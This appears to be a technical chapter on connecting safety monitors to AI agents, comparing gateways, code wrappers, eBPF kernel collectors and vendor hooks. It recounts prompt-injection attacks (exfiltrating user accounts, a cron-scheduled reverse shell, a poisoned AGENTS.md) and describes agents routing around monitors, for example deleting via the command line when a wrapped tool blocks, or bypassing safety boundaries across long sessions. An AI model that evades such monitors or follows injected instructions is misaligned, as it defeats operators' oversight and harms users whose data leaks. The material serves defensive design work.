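Before a monitor can run, somebody has to connect it to the agent. If this is hard enough, a company may put the monitor in a worse position or go without one.

Integration friction is the work of connecting a monitor and keeping it connected. Suppose the company in the storage example wants to check every deletion. An engineer needs access to the agent's code or to the machine it runs on. She has to change the agent, perhaps by wrapping its deletion tool, and route its deletion requests to the monitor, which may require new network rules and credentials. Somebody has to write the policy for which buckets the agent may delete. Whenever the agent's framework changes, somebody has to check that all of this still works.

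Reducing one part of this work often increases another. A monitor in the kernel needs no change to the agent's code, but installing it takes administrator rights on the machine, and a policy about invoices is hard to write in terms of system calls.

### The architectures in the AARM specification

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced in April 2026 that it had acquired the specification, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026).

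AARM describes four architectures. A gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. Code instrumentation puts the check inside the agent's own program. A kernel monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Vendor integration is for agents that run on a vendor's servers, and it requires the vendor's software to query the customer's policy service before each tool call.

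| Architecture | What someone must install | Who must agree | What it can hold | Errico's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A proxy, plus a new tool-server address in the agent's settings | Whoever runs the network | Tool calls sent through the protocol | Use it if most tools share a protocol such as MCP. Avoid it if tools bypass the protocol, if the policy depends on the agent's reasoning, or if the agent runs on outside infrastructure. |
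| Code instrumentation | A library or wrapper in the agent's code | The agent's developers | Any tool call on a path they have wrapped | Use it if the policy needs the user's request and the conversation. Avoid it if nobody can change or maintain the code, or if the framework changes fast. |
| Kernel monitor | eBPF programs and security hooks on the host | The host's administrator | System calls, such as opening a file or a connection | Use it as a backstop that is hard to bypass. Avoid it for policies that depend on context, on hosts the company doesn't control, and on Windows. |
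| Vendor integration | A policy service that the vendor's software can call | The vendor | Whatever the vendor's hook covers | Use it for hosted agents. It is no use without a hook, and unsuitable if the customer can't trust the vendor's implementation or can't accept the delay. |

Errico rates the integration effort as low for a gateway, medium for code instrumentation, none for a kernel monitor, and low for vendor integration where a hook exists. These ratings are his judgments, not measurements. The kernel monitor's "none" applies only to the agent's code, since somebody still has to get administrator rights and write rules in terms of file paths and network addresses. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor alone can't meet the specification, because it can't tell whether an action fits the user's request.

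The gateway's low rating depends on how many of the agent's actions pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect, including local files, background processes and scheduled jobs. By its analysis, a plain gateway is certain to check only one of them, tool calls sent over the web. Routing local tool servers through the gateway as well raises this to three. A gateway can therefore be quick to install and still leave much of the work of connecting the monitor undone. The count doesn't measure how often agents use each path, and the workload tested covered only four of the 15.

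Code instrumentation can cover more kinds of tool if the developer attaches it where it can pause the tool call. Errico suggests using callback handlers for LangChain, a framework closely related to LangGraph. But the callbacks in Ferrando's adapter only observe, so a developer who installed only these would have done most of the integration work and still be unable to stop a deletion.

The specification is also inconsistent about fail-open modes. It forbids any that bypass the policy, but its description of code instrumentation lists fail-open as an available setting and only recommends against it. A company that wants to claim conformance should follow the stricter rule.

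### A vendor's hook in practice

In September 2025, Microsoft added a hook of this kind to Copilot Studio, its service for building agents that run on Microsoft's servers. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reports that customers can connect their own monitor, Microsoft Defender or another company's product. Before the agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool's inputs and several identifiers. The monitor then has one second to approve or block the action.

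A customer who builds the monitor has to run a web service that accepts these requests. Microsoft's developer documentation specifies a test request for the initial setup, a token for authentication, a correlation ID for tracing each request, and a reply that allows or blocks the tool call. A customer who connects Defender instead doesn't have to write the service, but two administrators still have to coordinate the setup. According to Microsoft's instructions, a security administrator sends a web address to the administrator of Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, and both must use the same application ID.

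The setup takes fairly little work, but the hook limits what the monitor can do. AgentBouncer's language model took 3.3 seconds per decision, so it would miss the hook's one-second deadline. Microsoft says that at launch the agent treated a missing answer as approval. Pangea, which documents a monitor for this hook, describes a later version in which the customer chooses whether a timeout allows or blocks the call.

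Pangea also notes that the monitor can only allow or block a whole call, so it can't remove a secret from a message and let the rest through. AARM requires a vendor's hook to support changing an action, pausing it for a person and deferring it until more information arrives, so a hook limited to "allow" and "block" doesn't meet the specification. Such a hook could still stop the deletion of "invoices-2023", which may be all the storage company needs.

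Errico suggests that customers whose vendor offers no hook move the check to the tools they control. The storage company could put a gateway in front of its storage service to refuse deletions, but the company would have no control over the agent's other tools.

### When silence means something

A company that controls its own agents has to decide whether every action must pass through the monitor or whether some may bypass it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) discusses this choice for a system that records which agent did what, and on whose authority. The system collects records at each tool call but doesn't block anything. The paper compares three places to collect these records.

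A sidecar proxy is a separate program that runs beside the agent and receives its network traffic. It is hard to bypass if network rules block every other route out. A code wrapper is easier to add and faster, but it records only calls that go through it, so its coverage depends on how the agent's developers wrote the code. With instrumentation inside the service, the storage service would record each deletion it handled. This gives the most precise account of the operation and should work whichever client the agent used, but it is possible only for services the company controls. Mishra and Sharad expect companies to combine this instrumentation with a sidecar for wider coverage.

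Routing is mandatory if every action within a stated scope has to pass through the monitor, and best-effort if some actions can take another route. If the monitor recorded no deletions, an engineer with mandatory routing can conclude that the agent deleted nothing within that scope, but with best-effort routing the agent may have deleted a storage bucket from the command line.

In principle, silence under best-effort routing could still be weak evidence. Suppose the agent deletes one bucket in every 20 sessions, and each deletion has an 80% chance of passing through the monitor, the coverage that Mishra and Sharad assume in their simulations. After a session with no recorded deletion, the chance that one happened anyway is

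0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

That is better than the original 5%. But operators rarely know the coverage, and the missing calls aren't a random sample. If the agent uses the command line whenever the wrapped tool blocks a deletion, the monitor will miss the deletions the engineer most wants to know about.

Making routing through the gateway mandatory is a separate step from installing the monitor, and Mishra and Sharad leave it to whoever runs the deployment. The company could block direct connections from the agent's machine, or move the cloud provider's credentials from the agent to the gateway. Moving the credentials would stop the command-line deletion even if the network rules let a direct connection through, as long as the agent couldn't find other credentials. Neither measure covers everything the agent does on its own machine. Toyoda and colleagues point out that local file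 operations don't cross the gateway even when direct connections are blocked.

A lack of alerts can also mean that the monitor has crashed. If tool calls fail whenever the gateway is down, somebody will soon notice. But a crashed log reader looks the same as a working one with nothing to report, so its operator should send it a harmless test event from time to time and check that a report comes back.

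### One integration, item by item

Ferrando lists what it took to connect his incident-response agent to Reelay, the monitor that checks whether a repair has a recent approval and checkpoint. His list is one example of the work involved when a suitable adapter already exists.

| Item | Size | Can another application reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph adapter | 1, installed once | Yes, if it also uses LangGraph |
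| Guarded functions (the tools that must wait) | 6 | No, each application has its own tools |
| Fields selected from each event | 17 | Only after a review, because another rule may need different data |
| Abstraction (code that turns an event into the true-or-false inputs the rule needs) | 57 lines | Mostly not |
| Helper that classifies events | 15 lines | Mostly not |
| Monitor facade (code that passes inputs to Reelay and returns its verdicts) | 76 lines | Largely, if it also uses Reelay |

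The three pieces of code total 148 lines, including comments and blank lines. This total doesn't measure labour, since it leaves out the adapter, the application code that determines whether an approval is real, and the time spent deciding what the rules should be. Ferrando doesn't report how long any of this work took, and he leaves measuring configuration effort to later work.

A single line can also take a lot of thought. Reelay's rule counts steps, and collecting diagnostics is a step. If a developer filters out those events to reduce the load, an old approval will seem more recent than it is, and the gate may allow a repair that it should block. The package checks that the configuration has the right structure, but it can't check that the selected fields contain enough information for the rule.

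Later changes take different amounts of work for the same reason. A new rule that uses existing fields only has to be written and registered. A rule about something the events don't yet contain may require changes to the application or the adapter. Replacing Reelay would require a new facade and a new translation of verdicts, but the wrapped tools could stay as they are.

*AgentStepper* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of this work comes from pausing alone, because it describes a debugger with no safety rules to configure. The debugger can stop an agent before and after each model query and tool call, so that a developer can inspect or edit the query or call. Its developers connected it to three coding agents. For each one, they added five to seven calls to the debugger and changed 39 to 42 lines in three to five files. The numbers are small because these agents send all their model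 queries and tool calls through a few central functions. An agent whose tool calls are scattered through its code would presumably need more changes.

If these cases are typical, pausing an action takes fewer lines of code than describing what the action means for a policy. The comparison is rough because Ferrando's 148 lines don't include an adapter he had already written, while AgentStepper's count includes code to convert data between formats.

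*AgentStepper* counts lines because time would depend on how well the programmer knew the agent and how complicated the agent was. Line counts are easier to compare, but they leave out how long the work takes, which is what a company most needs to know when planning it. One of the agents, SWE-Agent, runs its tools in an isolated container and normally copies its changes out only when it submits a finished result. AgentStepper's developers had to trigger this copying after every tool call so that the debugger could display the changes. Working out how to do this may have taken far longer than the 42 changed lines suggest.

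### Keeping the connection working

The adapter needs attention even if nobody changes the agent's rules. Ferrando validated his package with LangGraph 1.2.14. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists version 1.4.4 as installed for its experiments on October 9, 2026, the month Ferrando's paper appeared. His adapter may still work with the newer version, but a company that upgrades would need to check, and could start with the 179 tests he reports as passing.

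A connection can fail without any error message. If an update renames an event, the monitor's subscription may no longer match it, so the monitor receives nothing. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to wrap it, the tool runs without a check. In both cases the monitor seems to be working and has nothing to report, so after each upgrade it's worth attempting a forbidden action in a test environment to check that the gate still refuses it.

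A gateway at the tool protocol is less affected by changes in the agent's framework, but it has to be updated when the protocol changes, as with MCP's switch to independent requests in July 2026.

### Is watching always easier to connect?

People often choose out-of-band monitoring because it seems easier to attach, and sometimes it clearly is. *GroundEval* (2026), a tool that scores agents from records of their runs, needs no instrumentation of its own for Microsoft Agent Framework because the framework already produces traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for such records. AgentSight, which monitors from the kernel, can attach to an agent without changes to its code. A gate would need at least a point where it could pause the action.

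Watching takes more work when the records are incomplete. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence with adapters for two agent systems. For DeepSeek Harness, a plug-in in the agent's loop can veto a tool call before it runs. For OpenClaw, the plug-in's hooks missed some sessions and messages, so the adapter also has a supervised helper program and a reader that follows new rows in OpenClaw's database. In the measurements of past evidence, the OpenClaw adapter only flagged problems. The inline connection therefore had fewer parts than the one that only watched, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

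Even complete logs may not show which actions belong together. Suppose two engineers give the same agent different tasks on the same afternoon. The storage log records a deletion and the chat log records a message, both under the agent's account. Mishra and Sharad prove that if logs don't identify the delegated task, more than one assignment of actions to tasks can fit them. By their count, tracing a task across several systems takes six to nine matching steps without a shared identifier and one or two with it. They counted the steps for their own design, so the exact saving is uncertain.

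The identifier has to be attached when the action runs, because nobody can reliably infer it later. Mishra and Sharad attach it with a gateway or wrapper between the agent and its tools. Their monitor never blocks anything, but installing it takes much the same work as installing a gate.

Storage is a smaller obstacle if the records leave out the content of messages and files. In Mishra and Sharad's small test deployment, each event took 588 bytes with the identifiers and 341 without them. An agent that acts every 6 seconds around the clock would produce about 8.5 megabytes a day. Full conversations take more space and may contain customer data that the monitoring team has no permission to read.

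If the vendor of a hosted agent gives the customer no logs, no access to the host and no hook, the customer can neither watch the agent directly nor pause its actions. But a vendor may offer an inline connection, as Microsoft does with Copilot Studio's hook. That hook is easier to use than any kernel monitor, which the customer couldn't install on Microsoft's machines.

A shared protocol can also make the inline design easier to set up. Suppose a company runs eight agents that all reach their tools through MCP. It can install a gateway by setting up one proxy and changing the tool-server address in eight configurations. Watching the same agents through the tools' own logs would require access to every provider's logs, a way to translate each format, and an identifier that every provider records. The gateway is probably less work, provided that the actions the company cares about go through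 MCP.

Once that proxy is in place, the company can set it to hold requests or only report them, as with Ferrando's MCP adapter. If the proxy holds requests, someone also has to set deadlines, decide what happens when the monitor fails, and restart the proxy quickly if all eight agents stop. The agents' owners may therefore agree to a proxy that only reports long before they agree to one that can refuse requests, even though the installation is the same.

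## Using one monitor across different agents

The company's proxy for eight MCP agents will work just as well for a ninth if that agent also reaches its tools through MCP. If the new agent works mostly on the command line, the proxy will record almost nothing, and the company will have to find out how much of its monitor it can reuse.

Portability is the extent to which a monitor works on other agents, frameworks or platforms without being rewritten. It is different from ease of installation. A developer can attach a callback handler to a LangGraph agent with a few lines of code, but the handler won't work on an agent that doesn't use LangGraph. Installing a kernel monitor may take weeks of negotiation with whoever runs the machine, but it can then cover every agent on that machine.

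Some parts of a monitor can sometimes be reused with a different agent when others can't. The collector gathers events, the rules determine which events are acceptable, and stopping an action requires a point where it can be held. The rule "delete a bucket only while the archive holds a copy" makes sense for any agent that can reach the storage service. But the code that reports deletions may work with only one framework, and some platforms have no point where a deletion can be held.

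### AgentSight: watching from the operating system

AgentSight is an open-source tool that keeps the collector outside the agent. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that agent frameworks change constantly, while the ways a program reaches the outside world change slowly. An agent needs the kernel to open files and start programs, and the network to contact its model. A collector that monitors the agent's use of both should therefore work with any framework.

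The tool relies on eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel and attach each one to an event, such as the start of a process. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden* that a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program before it can run. The verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. An accepted program runs whenever its event occurs. It can store information in tables called maps and send records through a buffer to an ordinary program outside the kernel.

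AgentSight collects two streams this way. The first is the agent's conversation with its model. This conversation is encrypted on the network, but the agent calls an encryption library to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives, so a probe on the library's functions can copy the readable text. The second is system events, such as program starts, file openings and network connections. To limit the volume, AgentSight's kernel programs pass on only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

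A program outside the kernel then works out which model response led to each event. It uses process ancestry to link a command to the agent that started it, even through several intermediate programs. It also checks whether the event came within a short window after the response (100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both. For example, if the model's response contains "invoices-2023", and 200 milliseconds later a child process of the agent starts the cloud provider's program with that name as an argument, all three checks link the command to that response.

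Finally, a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the joined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score. The agent doesn't wait for this analysis, so AgentSight is an out-of-band monitor, and its responses lag behind the agent's actions.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, repeating each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. Studying a code repository took 3.4% longer with AgentSight, writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer. The average is 2.9%, which fits the paper's claim of less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded that. The separate percentages aren't very reliable because there were so few runs and the differences can be small in absolute terms, such as 1.1 seconds for the 4.9% figure.

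AgentSight was also tested on a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent was asked to download and build a C program. The program's README file directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, and the agent did so. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score because it didn't fit the task. But the sequence included the transfer, so the list had already left the machine. The test is evidence that AgentSight can detect an attack, not that it can prevent one, and a single attack can't give an error rate.

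The other two case studies are better evidence of portability because the same collector covered two very different pieces of software. In one, AgentSight traced an agent built with CrewAI that kept repeating a failed web search. In the other, it followed six Claude Code agents working together.

### What the collector still needs

AgentSight depends on the platform, though it may work with any agent framework. According to its documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, live eBPF capture needs Linux and root privileges, which give full control of the machine. A customer can't get root privileges on a vendor's servers. The kernel's build can matter too. For example, the software vendor Harness has an eBPF collector for ordinary network services that requires particular kernel versions with an optional setting switched on.

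The encryption library is a less reliable place to attach a monitor than the kernel, because it can be part of the agent's own program. Older versions of Claude Code loaded a separate, standard copy of the library, which AgentSight could attach its probes to. A newer version had a different library built into the program, with the function names removed, according to eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026). The standard capture recorded nothing from that version until AgentSight's developers adapted the collector.

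Placing the collector outside the agent was supposed to avoid this kind of maintenance. The kernel events would presumably still have arrived, so an operator might have kept receiving records of files and processes without noticing that the model's side was missing.

The current version of AgentSight finds built-in libraries automatically when it launches the agent. It still can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor mostly runs on macOS or Windows, its encryption code is hard to reach, and its messages are in a format AgentSight can't interpret. AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead, which requires neither Linux nor root privileges. But AgentSight was designed to replace this kind of record, and its documentation warns that logs under an agent's control may be incomplete, disabled or modified.

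A portable collector can't necessarily stop actions. Harness notes that its product can't block requests in eBPF mode. This limit is specific to the product, since *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that uses eBPF to enforce rules inside the kernel.

### A file write without its reason

A collector that works at the kernel is more portable, but the data it collects loses much of its meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) illustrates this with a web browser. The operating system can restrict which files the browser writes to, but the browser controls which cookies go to which website, because that decision depends on information the operating system lacks.

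When an agent changes a configuration file, a kernel monitor's record can be identical whether an engineer requested the change or the agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page.

Rules can also be too general to enforce at this level. *ActPlane* uses the example "run tests before committing", which would suit almost any coding agent. Before the kernel can enforce it, somebody has to specify which tests count, and that differs between projects. ActPlane lets the agent declare the policy for the kernel to enforce, since the agent is closest to the task. Each project needs its own detailed rule, even though the enforcement mechanism stays the same. If the agent declares the wrong rule, the kernel would presumably enforce it.

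Another approach is to write rules about a small set of general actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for command-line agents. It runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds the command's outgoing network requests at a proxy. It translates the command's system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. A monitor that works at the level of the operating system can therefore still be inline.

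System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program, so Tether relies on a cautious approximation. If a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether treats b.txt as containing data from a.txt. If a.txt is secret, the agent may be unable to upload b.txt, even if the script wrote only today's date in it.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks, using one policy throughout and changing only the labels that marked which files were sensitive at the start. Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. This is good evidence that rules about general actions can carry over to new tasks. But the scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, which presumably include planting a deliberate bug in a file the agent may edit. It also excludes database queries and other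 interactions that Tether can't trace in detail, though Tether can block those completely.

### Actions that happen after the agent has gone

AgentSight's clues work best when an action follows soon after the model's response, in a process that the agent started. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent write a script and schedule it to run twelve hours after the agent finishes. Cron, the standard Linux scheduler, starts the script, so the script's process doesn't descend from the agent. By then, the time window for linking the script's actions to the model's response has also closed.

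*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching labels to whatever the agent touches. Like AgentSight, the tool uses eBPF to copy the agent's conversation with its model. It creates a label for each new, independent prompt it detects, and any program the agent starts inherits this label. If a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. Network connections can carry labels in the same way. At midnight, cron's process would therefore get the label of the conversation that produced the script.

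Labels can spread too far if many ordinary programs read labelled files and then write others. Much of the activity on the machine could soon appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt. If an earlier conversation influenced the new one through a file, the tool records a link between the two labels instead of merging them.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks, which it traced but didn't prevent. In the scheduled attack, a script opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the machine. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the connection back to the conversation that had produced the script. In the other attack, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that later sessions read for guidance. A new session then received an ordinary request and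 ran the planted command. AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file.

Over five runs of each task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time needed to study a repository, 8.0% to writing code and 7.7% to compiling. Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight on the same machine and found that it added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, respectively. The average, 2.9%, matches the original test, but the individual figures all differ. With labels switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster, which is almost certainly noise. Most of its extra delay seems to come from carrying the labels.

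They say that AgentSight would miss the link in both attacks. They infer this from AgentSight's design, and the inference is convincing, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also haven't measured how often a label connects unrelated things or fails to connect related ones, and two successful cases are too few to estimate either rate.

AgentLoupe also has portability limits. Like AgentSight, it relies on probes in the encryption library. It captures system calls only on x86-64 processors, uses a scanning feature that needs Linux 5.17 or later, and recognises conversations by keywords in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. An agent that uses another provider's format might need new keywords.

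Agent-Warden depends less on the platform because it collects less data. It follows labels through processes and ordinary files but doesn't read the model's traffic, so a new encryption library shouldn't affect it. Cui and colleagues tested it on both x86-64 and ARM processors, and it stores labels differently on kernels that lack newer features. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of their workloads, which differ from AgentLoupe's. But it can't recover what the user or the model intended, so it could show that an agent's process wrote a script but not which request led to it.

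### One format for many agents

Developers can also make a monitor portable by translating each agent's records into a common format. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reduces all activity to two kinds of event, tool calls and messages between agents. Separate collectors read the session files of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and match each tool call with its result, so the later analysis doesn't depend on which agent produced the record. *A^2E* (2026) similarly handles differences between frameworks in adapters, so developers can add a new framework without writing a new description of agent behaviour.

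The same approach works for gates. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a central server that checks actions against policies and returns its decisions to agents on different machines. The system comes with adapters for frameworks including LangChain, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK, so a company with agents on those three could keep all its policies in one place. An agent on an unsupported framework would need a new adapter.

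Events logged in the same format can still mean different things for different agents. *CSTS* (2026) makes this point about standard formats for security logs, which reduce differences in syntax but leave the meaning of events less stable. For example, two adapters might both produce a "delete" event with a bucket's name, but one sends it when the agent requests the deletion and the other when the storage service confirms it. A rule that limits an agent to ten deletions a day would then count every attempt, including refused ones, for one agent and only completed deletions for the other.

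An adapter can't supply a fact that the agent's software never recorded, so a rule sometimes lacks the information it needs. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) checked sample records in six vendors' formats against the same seven properties to see how much a later investigator could reconstruct, including who authorised a decision and why the agent made it. Completeness scores ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, equivalent to three and six of the seven properties. The agent's reasoning was a gap in every format. Solozobov did all the classification himself, with one worked example per format, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking vendors.

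The ability to block actions is probably the hardest part of a monitor to move between agents, because each platform handles blocking differently. A monitor for Copilot Studio has to answer within one second, while a Claude Code hook has to return a particular exit code or message. When a remote A2A agent sends a status update, there is no pending action to block. An adapter can translate "block" into the form a platform expects, but only if the platform supports blocking.

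These differences also matter to a company that keeps its gate but changes the monitor behind it. Ferrando proves that the gate's decisions stay the same if the new monitor gives it the same standard responses, including failures and missed deadlines as well as verdicts. A new monitor that applies the same rule on a slower server may miss deadlines that the old one met, which can change the gate's decisions.

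### When a monitor has enough information

Moving a monitor to a new agent usually changes what it receives. Ferrando gives a condition for when the new view is still good enough. Let τ be a history of events, obs(τ) the part of it that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer for that history, such as "allow" or "refuse". Let H be the set of histories that can occur where the monitor is running. The view is sufficient if, for every τ and τ′ in H,

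obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

In words, two histories that look the same to the monitor must need the same answer. An exact monitor exists if and only if this condition holds. If it fails, the monitor is in the same position as Reelay, which couldn't distinguish the wrongly labelled report from a harmless one. If it holds, the monitor can pick any history that fits its view and give the answer for that history, since all the others that fit need the same answer.

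In Ferrando's test across LangGraph and MCP, where each report needed approval for its own incident, he changed only what the monitor responsible for approvals received:

| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Events from LangGraph and MCP, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the identifiers | 1 | 0 |
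| Only the MCP events, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifiers, the monitor couldn't distinguish approving incident A and reporting on incident B from approving and reporting on the same incident. The MCP events alone contained no approvals. The agent could claim in the report request that it had approval, but the monitor rightly didn't count that claim as evidence.

The result shows that losing a single field can make the same rule wrong. The one unsafe report in six isn't a general error rate, though, because Ferrando wrote the paths and most of the unsafe reports had another fault the monitors could still detect, such as a missing approval or a forbidden destination.

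The condition also depends on H, which changes when a company moves its monitor to another agent. Suppose the first agent handles one incident per run, with a fresh monitor each time. An approval for A never appears in the same history as a report about B, so the monitor doesn't need the identifiers. If the company then moves the monitor to an agent that handles several incidents at once, the monitor can fail even though every event still arrives in the right format and nobody has changed the rule.

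An engineer can check for this before the move by listing pairs of histories that need different answers and seeing whether the new agent's events distinguish them. For the archive rule, one pair might be a deletion after a successful copy and a deletion after a failed copy. If the new agent's software reports only that it requested a copy, the two look the same, and the monitor needs another source, such as the archive's log.

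## Combining pausing and watching

A company can pause some of its agents' actions and only watch others. The storage company's proxy could hold every deletion, let every listing through, and record both for later review. Companies can also watch a whole trajectory and pause the session when it starts to look wrong, or use old records to improve the rules for pausing actions. Each combination prevents some effects and leaves others that people can only contain or repair.

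### Holding only the risky actions

Holding only the risky actions saves the most time when few actions are risky. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task of 500 actions would contain about four irreversible ones. If each check takes 3 seconds, holding those four adds 12 seconds, while holding all 500 adds 25 minutes. The 0.8% is rough, because Claude rated each call without seeing the rest of the session and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

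OpenAI's Codex pauses only the actions that reach outside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can read files, edit one folder and run commands without asking. If the agent tries to contact a server, for example, a separate model reviews the action before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The reviewer checked 720 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

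This gate prevents harm outside the sandbox if the reviewer recognises the harm. In synthetic tests the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

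The gate doesn't prevent any actions inside the sandbox, so if the agent ruins a file there, the user has to repair it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could also misbehave there without the reviewer receiving a request, so they recommend other kinds of monitoring as well.

Cursor has a similar reviewer. It can open the project's files before deciding, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They don't report how many of the blocks were wrong.

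Somebody still has to decide which actions are risky. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. R0 covers tools that only read. In R1 the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and in R2 it can get close enough for the owner to accept the difference. R4 includes effects that nobody can undo, such as sending a file to an outsider. By default, their gate requires approval for tools in R2 and above.

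Of 536 tools that agents reach through MCP, 172 (about a third) were rated R2 or above. That share is far higher than Anthropic's 0.8%, probably because agents read much more often than they delete and the two sets of ratings use different definitions.

The ratings are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, the new ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might notice a change before somebody reversed it. If a company wants to hold only its irreversible actions, its staff will probably disagree about which ones those are.

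Sorting actions one by one also misses harm that comes from a combination of them. Reading a customer's file may be harmless, and so may contacting an outside website, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore keeps a record of the session. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

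They replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent. In 29 of these runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate with the session record would have held that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a gate that checked only whether an action reads or writes. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate with the session record would have held actions for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler gate.

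Catching 11 more attacks takes only nine more requests, but all 11 catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In total, a person would have had to approve more than one in five of the 8,761 actions in the harmless runs, and few people would keep reading that many requests carefully.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor with separate parts for watching and pausing. One part records messages, tool calls and results, along with links between events that may depend on each other. The other pauses each action and uses that record to check it against the policy, so the record helps with these checks even if nobody reads it afterwards.

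### Preparing for repairs

Recording an action instead of holding it makes sense if somebody can repair the effect later. But most repairs need preparation before the action runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, covers reversing stored facts, half-finished tasks, and outside effects such as payments. Few of the surveyed systems could trace and reverse the consequences of a bad record, and even fewer could reverse outside effects. According to the survey, a system has to save the information for a repair at the time it acts, because it can't reliably work out later which effects to reverse.

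*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare in this way. SagaLLM writes compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each group of actions and keeps a list of what it has done, so a separate agent can undo the group.

In the storage example, the company could let the agent edit a file without approval as long as its software saves a copy first. The edit then has to wait for the copy, which adds a small amount of inline interception to a design that otherwise relies only on watching. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy move an action into R1 only if the software confirms the copy before the action runs.

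Restoring a saved copy of a file can cause further damage. In tests, it recovered the original contents but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edits when they were in a separate paragraph, and left the decision to a person when the edits overlapped. The longer people keep working on the changed file before a response, the less that response is likely to save.

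### Pausing the whole session

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had changed its safeguards after limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The earlier controls judged one action at a time, blocking disallowed actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. With the new model, each action could pass these checks while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

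Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's March monitor reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so the new one has a better chance of stopping such behavior.

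A pause prevents only what would have come after it. Suppose an agent copies customer invoices to a temporary bucket at action 40 and makes that bucket public at action 60. If the monitor flags the copying as suspicious and pauses the session at action 50, the invoices stay private and the company only has to delete the copy. If the agent instead makes the bucket public at action 42, the pause comes eight actions too late, and the company can close the bucket and try to find out who read the invoices. OpenAI doesn't say how often the July monitor checks or how long each check takes, so outsiders can't calculate how many effects it would prevent.

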